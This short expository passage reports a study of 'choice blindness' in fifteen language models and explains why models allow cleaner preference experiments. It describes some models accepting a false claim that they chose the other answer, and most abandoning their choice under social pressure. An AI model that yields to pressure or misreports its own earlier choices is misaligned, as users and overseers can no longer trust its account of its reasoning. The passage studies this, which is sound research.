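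Wu tested fifteen models for a version of choice blindness. After a model had chosen between two answers, the experimenter calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when its earlier message contained only its choice, without reasons. Some models had apparently detected the error by rereading their own arguments. Under explicit social pressure, the typical model abandoned its choice about 91% of the time. All these models are older than the current leading ones, which may behave differently.

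Language models allow cleaner experiments than people do. A researcher can start the same model afresh thousands of times, changing only the wording of the choice, and it will have no memory of its earlier answers. A preference that stayed the same through all those changes would not depend on the present context, though training would still have formed it. To see how training affects the preference, researchers can also train copies of a model on different data and give them the same choices.
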